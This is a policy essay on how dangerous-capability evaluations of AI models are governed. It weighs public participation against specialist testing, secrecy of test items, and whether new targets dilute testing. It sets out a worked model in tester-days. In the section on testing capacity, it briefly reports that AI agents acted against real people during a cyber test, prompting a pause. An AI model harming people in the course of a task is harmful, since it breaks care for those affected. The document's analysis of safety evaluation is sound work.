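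This is a good argument against approving a model simply because someone's estimate falls below a number, but it does little to support leaving the limit to developers. That is because a company that sets a capability threshold also judges how much risk is too much, without having to state that judgment. CFG, a European think tank, argued before the 2025 AI summit in Paris that reasonable but imperfect thresholds would protect the public better than waiting for the science to mature.

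A regulator could also settle several of the value judgements without estimating probabilities. It could decide which harms count, whether to compare a model with a world without AI or with rival models, and roughly how much worse a missed harm is than a needless delay. It could also require developers to treat a dangerous capability as present until tests rule it out. None of these decisions requires knowing how to build a weapon, so the public could take part in all of them.

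Britain's nuclear regulation shows one way to divide the work. When HSE wrote its limits, it answered to a commission whose members represented employers, employees, local authorities and the public. The commission was responsible for safety policy but could not legally tell HSE what to decide about any particular power station. A similar body for AI could set the limit and leave the testing to specialists. If Douglas is right, that body would also need to see how the specialists count doubtful results.

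## Expertise, secrecy and the risk of diluting dangerous-capability tests

If a public body sets the limits and specialists do the testing, someone has to decide which parts of an evaluation need a specialist. The philosopher John Dewey's general answer, in 1927, was that most citizens did not need the skill to investigate, as long as they could judge what the findings meant for their shared concerns. Two years earlier, the journalist Walter Lippmann had argued that modern life was too complicated for citizens to form a useful opinion on every public question. Each view fits some of the work in an AI evaluation.

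| Task | What it takes | Who can do it | Can it be public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming harms | Experience of AI or of its effects | Users, affected people, specialists | Yes |
| Judging how bad a harm would be | A plain account of the consequences | Anyone | Yes |
| Writing test items on a social harm | Experience of the harm, and help with test design | Affected people working with researchers | Mostly |
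| Writing test items on weapons or hacking | Years of professional training | A small number of specialists | Often not |
| Running the test | Engineers, secure computers, access to the model | Developers, institutes, specialist testers | In outline |

Anyone can name the danger that a chatbot might help someone start an epidemic and weigh it against other dangers. Very few people could tell whether a model's answer would help an attacker overcome a real difficulty or only repeat textbook material. A test written by someone who cannot tell the difference could overstate the danger or, worse, understate it.

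### What one hacking test required

A single evaluation can take a lot of specialist work. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a cyber range, a simulated company network for AI models to attack. An earlier range represented a small, weakly defended company, and in April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The new range, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

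*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. The institute also needed access that the public does not have, because the version of GPT-6.2 Astra it tested from 10 to 13 November had not yet been released by OpenAI and had its cyber safeguards switched off.

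GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run cost $168 in model use for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so all 23 together probably cost about $7,000. The months of expert work spent building the range must have cost far more.

Interpreting the result also takes expertise. The models were tested without safeguards, so their success does not show what a member of the public could do with the released product. A setup error also gave them more access at the start than the institute had intended.

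A hospital's manager and technicians could help the institute choose which network to simulate next and judge what a break-in would mean. The manager could not have built a simulated network like Zero Energy, but could tell the institute which systems a hospital cannot do without for even an hour. The technicians could say how far the hospital's network falls short of the good practice that Zero Energy mostly follows.

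### What has to stay secret

Some test items are dangerous to publish. A good question about a difficult step in making a weapon reveals which step is difficult, and the marking scheme may reveal how to get past it. Even harmless items lose their value if developers train models on them. Government testers can draw on national-security knowledge that others lack, and the AI Security Institute gives this as one reason for states to run their own evaluations.

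These reasons apply to the questions, the answers and some of the methods, but not to the name of the harm or the level of ability that should trigger a response. For example, OpenAI's published "Critical" threshold for hacking refers to flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems". People with no technical training can argue about the word "many", and someone who depends on a hospital might think one system is enough.

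Secrecy can also hide a test's flaws. When a developer withholds its weapons questions, even for good reason, outsiders can't tell if the questions are too easy. Testers could reduce this problem by publishing how many questions they used, who wrote and reviewed them, how human specialists scored on them, and what the test left out. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a technical report on Zero Energy, shows that testers can publish a good deal about even a very sensitive evaluation.

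Company secrecy is a separate obstacle. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute cannot legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. A company might be less willing to hand over an unreleased model if it expected a citizens' panel to see the results. With a legal right of access, the institute would no longer depend on that willingness, though the company could still object to the panel.

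### Patients who learned the science

Outsiders can acquire expertise. In *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, Epstein (1995) studied American activists who changed how researchers tested AIDS drugs. In the mid-1980s they campaigned for faster approval of experimental treatments. Later they set out to learn enough science to argue about the clinical trials themselves.

Mark Harrington, who became one of the activists' leaders, had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for the others. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled that Harrington's first talk to researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it. Richman later regarded Harrington as a sophisticated and important contributor.

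Researchers wanted "clean" data, so they often excluded patients who had taken other drugs. Terry Sutton, who was at risk of going blind from an infection, could not join a trial because he had already tried a different treatment. The activists pointed out that these strict rules made the data unreliable, because some patients lied to get into trials or secretly took other medicines once they were in. They argued that trials should look more like ordinary treatment. Some medical researchers already agreed, and the activists strengthened their side of the debate.

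Researchers then accepted a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines during some trials. Activists also became full voting members of the committees that oversaw AIDS drug research at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. People without scientific credentials thus helped improve an experimental method, which goes well beyond naming a harm.

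AI testers face a similar choice when studying whether a model helps beginners with a dangerous task. Forbidding all other help gives a cleaner comparison, but it may miss what people can do when they combine a chatbot with a search engine and a knowledgeable friend. A participant with no scientific training could point out this limitation.

But the activists had advantages that few groups share. Most of the leaders were white, middle-class, well-educated men, and their communities included doctors and scientists who could teach them. The activists could also put pressure on researchers, who needed patients to enrol in trials and follow the rules, while testers at the AI Security Institute do not need the public's cooperation to run a hacking test. Harrington could build his glossary from journals and conferences, but people cannot teach themselves from weapons tests that are kept secret.

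Epstein describes how the activists' success split them into "lay experts", who sat on committees, and "lay lay" activists, who did not. Some lay experts came to favor stricter trials, and others in the movement accused them of losing touch with the people they represented. Epstein found little or no evidence that researchers had co-opted the lay experts. But a member of the public who spends three years learning to judge biology tests will no longer see them as an ordinary member of the public does.

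### Farmers who knew the hills

Sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, had knowledge that scientists lacked. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed them after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. Rain had left radioactive caesium on the hills where their sheep grazed, and the government restricted the movement and sale of sheep that June. Officials expected the problem to pass within weeks, but the last restrictions in Cumbria didn't end until 2012.

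Scientists had based their forecast on clay soils, which keep caesium out of plants. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, the caesium stayed in the grass, and the sheep kept eating it. In one experiment, they spread a clay mineral on fenced plots to test whether it would reduce contamination. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition in a pen and spoil the results. The scientists went ahead, but later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason.

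The experiment depended on how sheep behave, which the farmers understood and the designers had got wrong. But the farmers did not work out the soil chemistry, and they could not have measured caesium without the scientists' instruments.

AI evaluations depend on this kind of knowledge too. Testers have to make assumptions about how nurses check a chatbot's advice or how quickly small companies install security updates, and nurses and small companies know whether those assumptions are right. For biological weapons, laboratory workers have the most relevant practical knowledge, and they are already specialists. Wynne's case is therefore a good reason to invite people who know a test's setting, but it gives little support to asking a random sample of the public to design the test.

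### The case that participation dilutes testing

Useful participants could still do harm if their suggestions took testers away from worse dangers. Dilution means a loss of quality or effort in dangerous-capability evaluations caused by adding other evaluation targets. The argument that participation would cause it has three premises:

1. Testing capacity is fixed.
2. Participants would move some of it away from severe risks.
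3. The move would let a severe risk through.

The British government's capacity to test AI has grown over several years. In June 2023 the government department responsible for AI employed one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls the institute's testing team the largest of any government-backed AI body.

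Funding for severe risks is also growing. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that the government's plan of 24 October 2026 gives four security programmes £415 million of the £621 million in listed AI funding. OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory. EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026) reports that the biosecurity programme will receive £165 million and that the plan also expands the institute's funding. Much of this money will pay for defences rather than evaluations, but it gives little reason to think that work on social harms is taking money away from work on severe risks.

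Public pressure can create testing capacity. Weidinger and colleagues describe how Ralph Nader and other campaigners pushed for the 1966 US law that set up a national vehicle safety agency. The government paid for more testing, so the campaigners did not have to compete with existing crash testers for a fixed number of hours.

Over a few weeks, though, the premise that testing capacity is fixed is close to true. Governments can approve funding faster than they can train specialists in hacking or biology, and the AI Security Institute pays less than private companies. It can also lose capacity without warning. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents had acted against real people during a cyber test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, put several teams to work on security and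 resumed most testing around the start of October. The interruption was unrelated to participation, but a new request would have been hard to fit in at the time.

Less evidence supports the second premise, that participants would neglect severe risks. American participants in a 2023 vote ranked misuse above every other specific risk, and weapons and cyberattacks stayed among Europe's four compulsory risks after a very large consultation. But neither exercise let people decide how testers spent their time. The risk of dilution also depends partly on whom the organisers invite. A meeting of groups that each campaign on one social harm might choose differently from a sample of the public, since none would have a particular reason to argue for biosecurity.

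New targets also do not always need the same staff as dangerous-capability tests. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists studies of sycophancy, persuasion and chatbots' effect on voters under "Human Influence", and tests of biological and chemical capabilities under "Chem-Bio". A psychologist who studies sycophancy could not take over a biology test. The two kinds of work may still compete for engineers, computing power and managers' attention. The institute has studied effects on society since its first year and has still built harder cyber ranges. It might have built them sooner without the social research, but nobody has published figures that would show whether it could have.

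Cutting the last hours of testing is most likely to make evaluators miss a severe risk when the capability is new, which is when a warning is most useful. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, so six runs would have been enough to raise the same warning as 12. But if a model is only beginning to acquire an ability and succeeds in 5 per cent of runs, 12 runs have a 46 per cent chance of showing at least one success, and six have a 26 per cent chance.

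A test with a low limit on computing power can make a model look less capable than it is. The AI Security Institute found that AI agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. Large evaluations can also be expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a broad set of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones.

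### A worked example

Suppose a team has 100 tester-days and spends them all looking for one severe harm. If the harm is there, the chance that the team finds it in t days is:

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−t/40)

Here e is about 2.718. The formula assumes that the team has the same small chance each day of finding a harm it has not yet found. The chance of having found it is 63 per cent after 40 days and 92 per cent after 100, so each extra day adds less than the one before.

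Participants now ask the team to spend 20 of its days on a new harm. The chance of finding the severe harm falls by 5.3 percentage points, from about 92 to 86 per cent, while the chance of finding the new one rises from zero to 39.3 per cent. If the two harms are equally likely to be present and finding either one prevents it, the new harm must be at least 13.5 per cent as severe (5.3 / 39.3) for the change to be worthwhile.

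This threshold is also the chance, 13.5 per cent, that 80 days of testing miss the severe harm. The remaining 20 days have a 39 per cent chance of finding whichever harm the team tests for. But if the team spends them on the severe harm, they make a difference only when the first 80 days have missed it.

If the harms are not equally likely, the threshold changes in proportion. A new harm that is ten times as likely to be present as the existing target needs to be only 1.35 per cent as severe. If the existing target is 100 times as bad as the new harm, the new harm must be at least 13.5 times as likely. Someone who thinks a model could cause the deaths of millions will reject most such moves, unless they consider that outcome very improbable.

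Budgets and staffing affect the answer as much as severity does:

| Situation | Chance of finding the severe harm | Chance of finding the new harm | How severe the new harm must be, relative to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 days move | Falls from 92% to 86% | 39% | 13.5% |
| 20 of 40 days move | Falls from 63% to 39% | 39% | 61% |
| 20 of 100 days move, but specialists are half as good at the new test | Falls from 92% to 86% | 22% | 24% |
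| Separate staff do 20 days on the new harm, with two days' help from the specialists | Falls from 92% to 91% | 39% | 1.1% |
| New funding pays for 20 extra days, for the new harm only | Stays at 92% | 39% | Any severity |
| New funding pays for 20 extra days, for either harm | 92% instead of 95% | 39% | 8.2% |

A small team has good reason to resist new targets, because the last 20 days it spends on dangerous-capability tests are still very productive. A well-funded team would lose much less by adding them. It also matters who does the new work. Biologists may be poor judges of whether a chatbot humiliates disabled people, so using them for that test wastes their skills and produces a worse test. Paying disabled people to do it takes almost nothing away from the biology test.

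The smooth curve is the example's weakest assumption. Zero Energy took months to build, and evaluators cannot detect anything with a half-built range. If the severe test needed at least 90 days to produce any result, taking away 20 days would cut detection from 92 per cent to zero, and the new harm would have to be 2.3 times as severe to justify moving those days. Participants could still change the following year's plan without ruining a test already under way.

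### Ways to limit the conflict

A developer or institute could protect a minimum amount of dangerous-capability testing and keep a separate, open list of other harms, but the minimum could take up nearly the whole budget. In the worked example, reaching a 90 per cent chance of finding the severe harm takes 92 of the 100 days, and the remaining eight give only an 18 per cent chance of finding the new harm. An open list without its own funding may therefore offer participants very little.

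The European code comes close to this design. It requires developers to assess certain risks and leaves them to consider a wider set for themselves, but it doesn't set a minimum number of tester-days. A company could meet such a minimum with easy tests, so regulators could instead specify what the tests must be able to detect, and have developers check that they work on a model that already has the capability.

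Britain has tried parts of an open list. In October 2024 the institute invited researchers from universities, industry and civil society to apply for grants of up to £200,000 for work on AI's wider risks to society, and it later announced 20 awards. These could total at most £4 million, compared with £27 million for a separate programme of research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. In November 2024 the institute also offered outsiders a bounty for new evaluations, but only of dangerous capabilities. Outsiders could therefore propose tests for capabilities the institute had already chosen and seek separate grants to study other risks, but the institute still decided what to fund.

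If tests are secret, a panel of vetted outsiders could read them in private and tell the public whether they match the published targets, whether the pass marks seem defensible and whether testers are withholding more than they need to. No developer or government appears to have tried this with tests of AI's weapons-related capabilities.

The nearest precedents did not involve secrets. AIDS activists voted on research committees, but the science was mostly open. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a board of residents whether local universities should be allowed to run genetic-engineering experiments that some biologists considered dangerous. The residents, who were not specialists in the field, heard months of evidence from both sides and recommended that the work go ahead with safeguards beyond the federal ones. Their review showed that lay people can make a measured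 decision about hazardous biology when they have time and access to experts.

Vetting would make this harder. Security checks would exclude some people, and those who passed could not discuss what they had read with the groups they were supposed to represent. This could formalize the kind of split that Epstein found among AIDS activists. Panel members would also need specialist advisers who did not work for the developer, or they would have to take the developer's word for what an answer meant.

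Having experts draft a test and participants check it takes fewer resources. Researchers used a version of this method in the workshops on erasure, though participants tended to approve what they saw. For a weapons test, participants could check a public version that leaves out the dangerous items but still describes the imagined attacker, the harm, the pass mark and the treatment of doubtful answers. AIDS activists often began similarly, by taking the written plan for one trial and learning the science they needed to question it.

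General guidance on testing would also suit this kind of check, because it covers methods and need not contain dangerous material. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of government institutes completed its first such guidance in July, and met in Seoul with industry leaders and civil society organisations. Sending the next draft to those civil society organisations would take little of the specialists' time. If it took two of the 100 days in the worked example, the chance of finding the severe harm would fall by less than half a percentage point.
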